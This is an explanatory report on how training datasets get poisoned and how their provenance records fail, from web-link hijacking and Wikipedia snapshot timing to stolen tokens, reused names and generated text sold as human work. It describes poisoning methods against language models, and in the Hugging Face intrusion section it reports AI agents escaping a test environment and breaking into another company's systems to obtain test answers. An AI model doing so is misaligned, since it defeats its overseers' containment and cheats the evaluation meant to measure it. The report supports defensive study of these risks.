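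The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where a standard integrity check is missing, so it reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that the check was missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had appeared without it after they first posted their results. The reviewers were right about the cryptography, but developers who download a list without the check are still vulnerable.

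### Malicious edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month for developers to download, and does not allow crawlers to copy its live pages. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same bytes. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words that Google used to train BERT, and many later datasets also draw on the snapshots.

Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers revert much of the vandalism within minutes, but their corrections don't change snapshots that have already been taken. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps the edit even after moderators revert it. The snapshot's provenance record would be completely accurate, because the article did contain that text when the snapshot was taken.

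The attacker's edit fails if it comes after the snapshot has captured the article, or so early that a moderator reverts it first. An edit made in time therefore succeeds with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that someone reverts it before the snapshot reaches the article. Carlini and colleagues estimated p from 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They could not observe exactly when a snapshot reached each article, so they calculated the earliest and latest possible times and always used the one less favourable to the attacker. On average, 6.5% of the edits would have been included in the snapshot.

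So if an attacker had edited every article once, the snapshot would have kept the malicious text in at least 6.5% of them. Nobody could edit on that scale, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive users. For an attacker targeting a single article, 6.5% is better read as a cautious estimate of the average chance of success per attempt, and they can try again. NSA's guidance states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5%" of Wikipedia, which turns a lower bound into an upper one. The estimate does favour the attacker in one way, because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. They also made no edits, for ethical reasons, so nobody has tested the figure on the real site.

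Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates for the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers also depend on them more heavily. For example, multilingual BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

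### Keeping only the pictures that still match

Against split-view poisoning, the maintainer can publish a hash with each address. If x is the picture that the maintainer saw, the list includes h = H(x), where H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The developer's software receives a picture x' and keeps it only if

H(x') = h

If a stranger has replaced the gardener's picture of an apple, the two values differ and the software drops the entry. The stranger can still remove a picture from the dataset this way, but cannot add a new one.

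The hash check rejects images changed by a website redesign as well as those changed by an attacker, because resizing, cropping or recompressing an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, for which they had the files as downloaded in 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched. A developer who applied the check strictly would discard the other 1.8 million and train on a third of the original dataset, although as far as anyone knows, hardly any of the discarded images were malicious. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that in some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year.

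A *perceptual hash* tolerates small changes. It reduces a picture to a short code for its overall visual pattern, so a resized copy gets the same or a very similar code, and the software accepts any code that is close enough. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. They would catch a crude version of the simulated attack, in which one picture replaced 1,000 different ones. But researchers have shown how to alter a picture until its perceptual hash matches another picture's, which is infeasible with SHA-256. An attacker could alter the poisoned pictures in this way, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

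The NSA suggests that curators periodically download their own datasets again and remove or review whatever has changed. Review could keep many harmless pictures in the dataset, since a curator could approve the new version and publish its hash. For Conceptual Captions, curators would have to review 1.8 million pictures.

Even a perfect match doesn't show whether an image changed before the maintainer computed its hash. LAION (2024) reports that it hashed the images of LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues, although the links came from Common Crawl data collected up to September 2022. If someone replaced an image between those dates, the published hash matches the replacement. The problem is probably worse for LAION-400M. Its original files are gone, so its hashes must come from a later download, and 183 million of its images had already changed by August 2022.

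A person and a model can find different things in the same file, even when its hash matches. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDF files whose displayed text differs from the text that software extracts. Both versions are in the same bytes and share one hash, so a curator who reads the page on a screen and then hashes the file may approve text they never saw. Many PDF readers for language models were vulnerable, and lightweight defences reduced the problem without removing it.

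All these checks rely on an honest maintainer. Carlini and colleagues also propose recording the complete list of addresses, captions and hashes in a transparency log, so that an attacker who took over the maintainer's systems could not secretly give different lists to different developers.

### Shuffling or delaying a snapshot

Hashes are no help against frontrunning, because the snapshot never changes after its release. What helps is to make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over L hours, an attacker could not know when the snapshot would reach a given article. With an average of Δ hours before moderators revert a malicious edit, the protected share is

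1 − Δ/L

For English Wikipedia, Δ was about 2.5 hours, so spreading a snapshot evenly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles and leave an attacker with about a 10% chance of success. This figure is not comparable to the 6.5% for Wikipedia without the defence, because the 6.5% assumes the worst for the attacker at every step and the 10% is an average. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reversions that took more than an hour, since an attacker who can predict the snapshot to within an hour has roughly that chance. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit.

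The second method is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Moderators caught about half of the malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the surviving share from about 50% to 10%. Only corrections from trusted moderators can be applied, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

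Neither method catches an edit that moderators never recognise as malicious. An attacker could edit a rarely visited article or one in a language with few moderators, or make changes that look harmless to a human reader but still affect a model.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the lists gained SHA-256 hashes of their images. Hashes only help if the download script checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, both had hashes, but the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could check them.

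LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared the hashes from early 2023 with child-protection groups' lists of known abuse images and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them.

Smaller projects have also adopted the practice. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) describes SonoCorpus, a collection of medical images with a published hash for every file. A hospital or laboratory that obtains the images from their original sources can use the hashes to confirm that its copies match.

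| Dataset | Published hashes of the images |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Yes, before the 2023 study |
| CC3M, Conceptual Captions 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256, added after the researchers' warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC (all 2023) | None when Carlini and colleagues checked |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | MD5, computed in early 2023 |
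| SonoCorpus (2026) | MD5 |

MD5 has the same weakness as SHA-1. An attacker who owned a website from the beginning could exploit it, but the buyer of an expired domain could not, because the buyer would have to match the hash of a picture that somebody else made.

Whether anyone checks the hashes depends largely on img2dataset, the program that probably accounted for about 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to it, but the option was off by default as of April 2025, according to the program's documentation, PyPI's *img2dataset*. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every picture, but doesn't compare the hash with anything unless the user asks. The documentation recommends the check to anyone who wants to be "extra safe", and warns that it drops some good pictures. A developer could compare the stored hashes with the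 published ones later, unless the list has only MD5 values, because the two functions give different results for the same file.

LAION's announcement claims that its hashes ensure no unknown image can enter a training set, but this is true only for developers who turn on the hash comparison. In their reply to the reviewers, Carlini and colleagues explain that LAION-400M's hashes are optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. That preference is understandable when developers can see that the comparison discards most of the dataset and nobody has yet found an attack.

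People still use these lists. In June 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month. The page had no dataset card, where a publisher would normally explain how to check the hashes. In *File checksums*, a user named jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a large download, and a staff member answered that Hugging Face already keeps a SHA-256 hash of each file. For a list of addresses, users can check that hash to confirm that the list arrived intact, but it doesn't verify the pictures at those addresses.

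The problem is larger for video. LAION's *Open by default* describes a collection of 1.3 billion video addresses, from which LAION has downloaded 80 million videos. A maintainer can hash only what it has downloaded, so LAION could supply hashes for at most about 6% of the list.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their 2023 paper. In May 2025, NSA guidance still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taking place twice a month at known times, and recommended that Wikipedia shuffle or delay them. This is only weak evidence that the procedure had not changed, because the guidance relies on the 2023 paper for its account and may have repeated it.

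Common Crawl cannot adopt either defence so easily. Its digests protect a page from the moment of the crawl, but it has no earlier, approved version to compare the page with and no moderators whose corrections it could wait for. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA both suggest looking for agreement between sources instead, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose every genuine picture that appears on only one. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check what they collect not to use web-crawled datasets until there is some way to establish trust in them.

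## Entry through hosting platforms: stolen credentials, reused names and impersonation

Developers who don't want to crawl the web themselves can download an existing dataset, often from Hugging Face. They request it by a name that combines the owner's account and the dataset's title. Suppose the university with the forum questions has published them as example-university/forum-questions. A training script sends that name to the site and receives the files stored under it.

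Hugging Face stores its models and datasets in Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a set of files. Each version, called a *commit*, has its own identifier. A script that gives only a model's or dataset's name normally receives the latest commit, as Saraf and Balassiano explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). If the university adds 200 questions tonight, tomorrow's training run will include them. This is useful when the university corrects mistakes, but the script will also accept files from anyone else who gains control of the name. A script can instead request a specific commit, which later changes don't affect.

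A provenance record that gives its source only as example-university/forum-questions is ambiguous in the same way. It stays accurate even when the files change, so nobody can tell from it which files a developer trained on.

### Leaked credentials

Programs log in to Hugging Face with an access token, a long string that works like a password. Programmers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a search for such tokens by the security company Lasso in November 2023. Lanyado searched public GitHub and Hugging Face pages for strings in the token format, then used Hugging Face's login service to check whether each one worked.

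The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to an organisation's repositories. Lanyado had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and an attacker with the same access could have added poisoned examples under the real owners' names.

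Lanyado created a model repository called "test" in the account where Meta publishes its Llama models, which proved that the write access was real. Lanyado reports no change to any dataset. Many of the organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens on the day they heard. Lanyado does not report whether anyone else had found the tokens first, and checking would have required going through the history of each dataset.

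Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports a much larger search by Truffle Security, this time for credentials inside the training data. The post is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions events from July. Truffle scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One was a key to a company's Amazon cloud account, which someone had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The exchange ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, which other people copied about 18 times. Deleting the key from one dataset would have left it in the others, so the company could prevent its misuse only by revoking it.

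Few of the 221,303 credentials would let a thief edit a dataset on Hugging Face.

| Working credentials | Number | What they could mean for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokens with write permission | 237 | A thief could change any dataset or model that the token's owner can edit |
| Hugging Face tokens with administrator rights over an organisation | 70 (perhaps included in the 237) | A thief could change the organisation's datasets |
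| GitHub tokens with full write permission | 223 | A thief could change datasets kept on GitHub, or scripts that collect and clean data |
| Amazon keys that can list storage | 907 | A thief might reach stored training data, but Truffle did not test whether the keys allow writing |
| Database logins | 8,594 | A thief might alter records that someone later exports as training data, although many of the databases look like tutorials and side projects |

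The 237 write tokens are about 0.1% of the total. Their number does not show how many datasets were at risk, since an account may own anywhere from no datasets to hundreds. Nor does the difference between 237 and Lanyado's 655 show that the problem has shrunk, because Lanyado searched code on two sites and Truffle searched only datasets on one.

Lanyado had urged Hugging Face to look for exposed tokens and cancel them. The company later announced such changes after a break-in at Spaces, where users host small applications on its site. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* quotes the company as saying it had removed organisation-wide tokens and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked ones. Hugging Face also planned to replace ordinary read and write tokens with "fine-grained" ones, which an owner can restrict to particular repositories.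 The system evidently misses some leaked tokens, since Truffle still found live write tokens in Hugging Face's own public datasets.

A thief with a write token can also change the provenance record. On Hugging Face, the page describing a dataset is a file in the same repository as the data, so one token is enough to edit both. The thief could add 2,000 poisoned questions and a line stating that they come from the forum's 2023 archive. The repository's history would attribute the change to the university. A careful reader could still see that the dataset had changed and when, but would have no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

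### Names that change hands

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can then register its name. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what happens to scripts that still use the old name. An attacker can register the name much as they would buy an expired web domain, except that registering an account is free.

Suppose first that the university deletes its account. Scripts that request its dataset fail, and at least some developers will investigate. If a stranger then registers the name and uploads a dataset with the same title, the scripts start working again but download the stranger's files.

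Now suppose the university moves its datasets to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so scripts keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger registers the old name and recreates the dataset's title, the redirect stops and the scripts download the stranger's files. This version is more dangerous because the developers never see an error.

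Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack with models. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI systems, lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and marks the ones that Google has verified as deployable. Some of the verified models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. Once Vertex AI deployed the model, they could enter the isolated container it ran in, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it would have given an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers then removed the code.

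They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could register. An attacker could have reached these projects, but the article doesn't describe a real attack on any of them.

After hearing from the researchers in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared, and it blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their September 2025 article mentions no change at either company. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also reports a change only at Google. Google's scan doesn't protect developers who download models directly from Hugging Face.

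The attack should work for datasets too, because an account's datasets and models share an account name. Saraf and Balassiano did not test this and counted only models. An attacker could poison training data without running any code on the developer's machines. They would need files that the old scripts could still read, which would be easy to produce if copies of the original dataset survive elsewhere. They could upload the original questions with a few hundred of their own mixed in, and the training run would finish normally.

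Reused names can also mislead someone checking a dataset's history. The researchers found abandoned names in documentation, example notebooks and working code. Lineage records contain such names too. If a record correctly states that a dataset derives from example-university/forum-questions, a reader who follows that name may now arrive at the stranger's page.

### Lookalike repositories

An attacker can also open an account under a new name and hope that people mistake it for a trusted one. On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as a release from OpenAI. OpenAI had introduced the real Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the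 fake repository copied the real model's description page almost word for word and included a program that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows computers.

The fake repository was among the site's top trending when HiddenLayer found it, with more than 200,000 downloads in a day. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, puts the count at 244,000 and reports that the repository briefly ranked first. Hugging Face then disabled it. HiddenLayer thought the downloads were probably inflated, so the count is a poor estimate of the number of victims. But the high count may have helped attract victims, because people tend to trust a repository that thousands of others seem to use.

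Copying the page let the attacker fabricate a lineage with little effort, because OpenAI had already written a plausible history. Most of the page probably described the real model accurately, but not the files stored beside it. A developer who compared the text with OpenAI's would have found a close match, so to detect the fake they would have had to notice that the account wasn't OpenAI's.

The fake contained malware that stole credentials, and HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the program to replace every credential on the machine. HiddenLayer did not report any poisoned training data, but an AI developer's credentials might include tokens with write access to datasets. A team might also use a tool like Privacy Filter to clean its training data, and a fake version could then alter every document it processed.

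An attacker could copy a dataset's page in the same way. The fake dataset might be harder to detect than the fake model, because malware scanners look for harmful code and poisoned examples can be entirely ordinary text. HiddenLayer's report doesn't show that anyone has tried this.

Attackers can imitate a platform's own services as well as its users. Hugging Face runs a bot that converts models into a safer file format and proposes the converted version to the model's owner as a change. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes how researchers found a way to impersonate the bot. An attacker could have used this method to send changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot, and even to replace models. If an owner accepted such a change, the repository's history would show a genuine approval of a malicious file. The researchers worked with models,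 but a dataset owner who accepts changes from a familiar bot without reading them takes a similar risk.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A stolen token lets an attacker change only what one account can edit, but in July 2026 intruders got into the systems that run Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses in that process to run code on a server. The intruders then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

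Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could break into computer systems, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped from the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

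The dataset in this case was malicious because of what it did to the computer that processed it. It was not data poisoning, because its purpose was not to change a model trained on it.

Hugging Face first reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 27 July it published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with the test. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server.

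*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a second-hand account on Philipp Dubach's website, reports that the agents obtained write permissions, which could have let them make changes as well as read, and reached a small number of Hugging Face's source-code repositories. It adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code and no sign that the agents had written to a database from the servers it examined. Hugging Face's first disclosure had already reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Nobody has reported a poisoned training example from the incident.

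This is fairly good evidence that the public datasets are intact. Hugging Face worked from detailed logs and brought in outside forensic specialists, and the agents were looking for test answers, so they had no obvious reason to alter other people's data. But the company was investigating its own systems, and it could search only the actions it had recovered and the servers it had examined. An intruder who wanted to poison data would also have had more reason to hide the changes.

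Such an intruder could do more damage to provenance records than a token thief. A thief who uses the university's account to edit its dataset leaves a new commit in the public history, but an intruder with full write access to the platform's storage and databases could change the files, description page, history, upload dates and displayed hashes together. The site would then show a consistent but false record. The dataset's owner would have played no part in the change and might not notice it.

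A developer can check for tampering by comparing the current files with a copy from before the intrusion. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so a copy from 10 July or earlier would work. The developer could also check the files against a signature or hash that the dataset's owner published outside Hugging Face. Without any of these, the developer can rely only on Hugging Face's own records.

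### Fixing a version

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request models by commit, which software engineers call *pinning*. Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing its contents together with the previous commit's identifier, as in a hash chain, so changing the files in a commit changes its identifier. Git normally uses SHA-1, but the known weakness of that function doesn't help someone who takes over an abandoned name or buys an expired domain.

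The identifier has to be that of a commit. Many scripts instead give a branch name, such as "main", or a release label, such as "v1.0". The owner, or a thief with the owner's token, can point either of these to a different commit.

Pinning works better against some of these attacks than others, and it matters when the developer chose the commit.

| Attack | Developer who chose a commit before the attack | Developer who chooses one afterwards |
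|---|---|---|
| Thief edits the dataset with a stolen token | Still receives the original files | May choose the poisoned version |
| Stranger takes over an abandoned name | Receives the original files or an error | May choose the stranger's version |
| Impostor opens a lookalike account | Unaffected if the commit came from the real account | May choose the impostor's version |
| Intruder changes files inside the platform | Protected only if the developer's software recomputes the hashes | May receive false files with matching hashes |

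Both outcomes in the second row are safe for the developer, but an error is more likely, because a new repository under the old name won't contain the old commit unless the stranger also uploads the original history.

The researchers also recommend scanning important models and keeping private copies, which later changes on the platform can't affect. They advise developers to search their code for old names, including in comments and default settings. All of this applies to datasets too, but pinning a dataset of web addresses only keeps the list from changing, and the pictures at those addresses can still change.

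A pinned script also misses corrections, which is its main drawback. If the university removes a poisoned file in release 4, a developer pinned to release 3 will keep training on it. Someone on the team has to follow new releases, read what changed and decide whether to switch. A small team may reasonably find it easier to accept the latest version of everything, particularly for a dataset that changes often.

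Adding the commit identifier to the provenance record takes almost no effort. If a lineage entry gives the identifier as well as the name, anyone who has kept a copy of the repository can check whether it contains the version the entry refers to, even after the account has been deleted or passed to someone else.

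## Entry through contributors, labellers and generated data

Even a pinned dataset from the right account can contain false statements by the people who supplied it. Suppose the university pays a contractor for 5,000 answers to its forum questions, and the contractor says that graduate students wrote them. If a chatbot wrote them, the university will still enter "written by graduate students" in its provenance record in good faith. The false entry involves no break-in, since the contractor had permission to send data and the pipeline copied the contractor's statement accurately.

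### A malicious contributor to a fine-tuning set

Companies often fine-tune models on conversations that users contribute, either by submitting transcripts or by using a hosted chatbot that keeps them. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied what one malicious contributor could do to such a dataset. Their attacker wants to recover the questions other people contributed, perhaps to rebuild a company's private dataset. The attacker knows the general subject of the data but not which model the company uses, and can see only the model's text output after its release.

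Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a question the attacker supplies. A model trained on enough of these examples tends to answer similar requests with questions from its training data, including other people's questions. After the model is released, the attacker asks it for questions on hundreds of topics and collects the replies.

Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones and fine-tuned four models on each of two datasets. The effect varied widely. For Qwen2.5-14B on a mathematics dataset, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% (about 120 questions) without poisoning to 8.44% (about 425) with it. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset of mathematics and code, it rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The attack was usually weaker when contributors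 could write only their side of the conversation and a chatbot wrote the replies.

The provenance record for these examples could be entirely true, since a user did contribute them. A developer who wants to catch them has to look at the text, so Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors, which flag unusual text. They scored each with F1, the measure from the MirGuard tests, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) with *recall* (the share of poisoned examples that the detector flagged):

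F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A low value of either precision or recall lowers the F1 score. The best result came from a detector called CVDD when it examined only the replies. Its precision was 0.369 and its recall 0.388, for an F1 score of 0.378. It found about 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 65 honest ones.

Removing those 38 might not have weakened the attack at all. CVDD would have left about 60 poisoned examples, and in a separate test on the same dataset, 50 raised the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-14B to 8.84%, slightly higher than with 100. Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example. Its F1 score was 0.024, which is unsurprising because a request for a question about matrices looks harmless on its own.

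Furukawa and Oprea gave the detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know. But they removed duplicates before running the detectors, and the published scores imply that the 100 poisoned examples contained only about five different requests. A developer who counted repeated requests first might have noticed the poison, although an attacker could respond by rewording each request.

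### Labels borrowed from antivirus programs

A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of labelled examples may take the labels from another program. Developers of malware detectors commonly collect files from a service such as VirusTotal, which scans each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines, and treat the engines' verdicts as *ground truth*, the answers a model should learn to reproduce. Anyone can submit a file, and paying customers can download submitted files with their verdicts.

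*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this arrangement. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, byte patterns found in known malware. A learned detector usually weighs features of the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the features the learned detector uses.

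An attacker can alter a known piece of malware until antivirus engines label it harmless, then submit it along with many slight variations. A developer who collects these files will train a detector on them with the label "harmless". The detector may then learn to let through the original malware too, because it closely resembles them. The attacker can also add patterns from malware to a harmless program, so that the engines flag the altered copies and the detector learns to block the genuine program. Yang and colleagues call this defamation. Neither attack requires any knowledge of the detector.

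They tested the attack with 13 antivirus engines and eight detectors of different designs, using 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. A file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines agreed. With about 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misclassified the original targets 92.08% of the time. The paper emphasises that each target required only 0.06% of the training set, but the files for all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. With about five poisoned files per target, the attack succeeded 56.25% of the time. The detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a routine test would probably not have revealed a problem.

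Yang and colleagues then applied six published defences at the higher dose. Five removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious, and the sixth trained several models on separate parts of the data and combined their votes. The attack still succeeded 82.14% to 86.67% of the time on average, although the paper's results for individual detectors average slightly higher, at 82.9% to 87.1%. The filters failed because they look for examples that stand out, and the attack's files resembled normal ones. Among the exceptions, one filter cut the attack's success from 100% to 55% against a detector that reads files as images.

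The evidence from outside the laboratory is stronger for defamation. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of engines that reported malware rose from 0 to 25.9. Developers often label a file as malicious if about ten engines report it. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a developer would still have labelled most of them correctly. The experiments assume that the developer collects the attacker's files, but a developer who checks who submitted each file or removes near-copies might exclude them.

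A record for one of these files might read "harmless, according to 13 antivirus engines, 3 March 2026". The developer wants to know whether the program would damage a computer, but the engines only check for patterns they recognise, so the record could report their results accurately and the file could still be harmful. Using 13 engines instead of one doesn't fix this when an attacker can test a file against all of them before submitting it.

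The record would be more useful if it also stated who submitted the file. Yang and colleagues recommend separating public submissions from trusted collections and limiting the weight of near-identical files. They also recommend getting other evidence if the engines disagree or suddenly change their verdict, for example by running the program in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Getting that evidence takes much more work than reading a verdict, which is why developers borrowed the labels.

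### Generated text sold as human work

Workers paid by the task have a reason to let a chatbot do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) published an early measurement of this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

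GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, had recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in a trial, so the researchers trained their own classifier for this task. They also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human-written, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for a chatbot's. But the sample was small, and the lower estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 45%. The researchers had also chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

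More recent evidence suggests that the practice has persisted. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had generated. Six of those 44 had kept at least some of these answers in their data without marking them. The survey measured how many researchers noticed the problem, not how many workers used a model. For the latter, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another such marketplace, admitted using one for open-ended questions, and others presumably did so without admitting it. Nine of the 155 researchers also reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

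Commercial suppliers have had the same trouble. Scale AI ran a programme that was supposed to provide Google with work by experts. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid. If Google had recorded the source as "subject experts, via Scale AI", the entry would have named the supplier correctly but misdescribed where this work came from.

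In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that companies working for OpenAI have dismissed contractors who used AI to do their tasks. Mercor, one of these companies, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Reviewers had internal instructions not to use detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge a contractor's overall pattern of work instead. Warning signs included repetitive wording and tasks finished very quickly. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. But Cox's evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some documents, so it cannot show how common the practice is or how much generated text reached a model.

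Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training. A record of that work would correctly state that a person had compared the responses. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

Even the worker's name in a record may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group whose organiser offered verified accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Such platforms generally check identity by linking an account to a phone number, address, identity document and tax number. This shows who opened the account, but someone else may be doing the work.

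### The field that names the generating model

A false entry about how text was written affects security as well as quality and value for money. Suppose a developer learns that an attacker tampered with version 2 of a certain model last spring, and wants to remove everything that version wrote from its training data. If the provenance records identify the model and version, the developer can search for them. If the records list only "ChatGPT, version unspecified", as many do, the developer has to discard far more text than necessary or risk keeping some from the tampered version. If they list the text as "written by graduate students", the search will miss it. Reading the text may not reveal the problem either, because generated data can pass on hidden traits of the model that produced it.

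The people best placed to know which model wrote a text are often the ones with a reason to hide it.

| Party | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Knows how they wrote the text | May lose the job by admitting that they used a model |
| Company that runs the task website | Keystrokes, pasting and time taken | A worker can retype a chatbot's answer |
| Supplier that resells the finished text | Style, and similarity between workers | Honest writing can look generated, and careful prompting can make generated text look human |
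| Developer that buys the text | The same, plus whatever records the supplier provides | Has only the supplier's word for how the work was done |
| Company that operates the chatbot | Its own logs, if it keeps them | Would have to agree to search other people's conversations |

A buyer could require the keystroke and timing records along with the text, which would at least force a dishonest supplier to fabricate more evidence. Veselovsky and colleagues could check their 46 summaries because they ran the task themselves, but a developer who downloads a finished dataset usually gets no such records. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from model-assisted ones by the text alone.

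The source field in a data record is easier to verify when nobody is trying to pass generated text off as human. A developer that runs the generating model on its own machines can log the exact version. An outside provider could attach a signature naming the model to each output, which would let an honest supplier prove the source. But a worker who wanted to claim the text as their own would leave the signature out.

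### Invented authors and dates in code

Code seems to come with better records than text. Programmers usually keep it in Git, where every commit lists an author's name, an email address and a date. A developer who wants reliable code for training might therefore prefer commits by well-known programmers. To avoid machine-written code, the developer might also accept only commits dated before chatbots became common.

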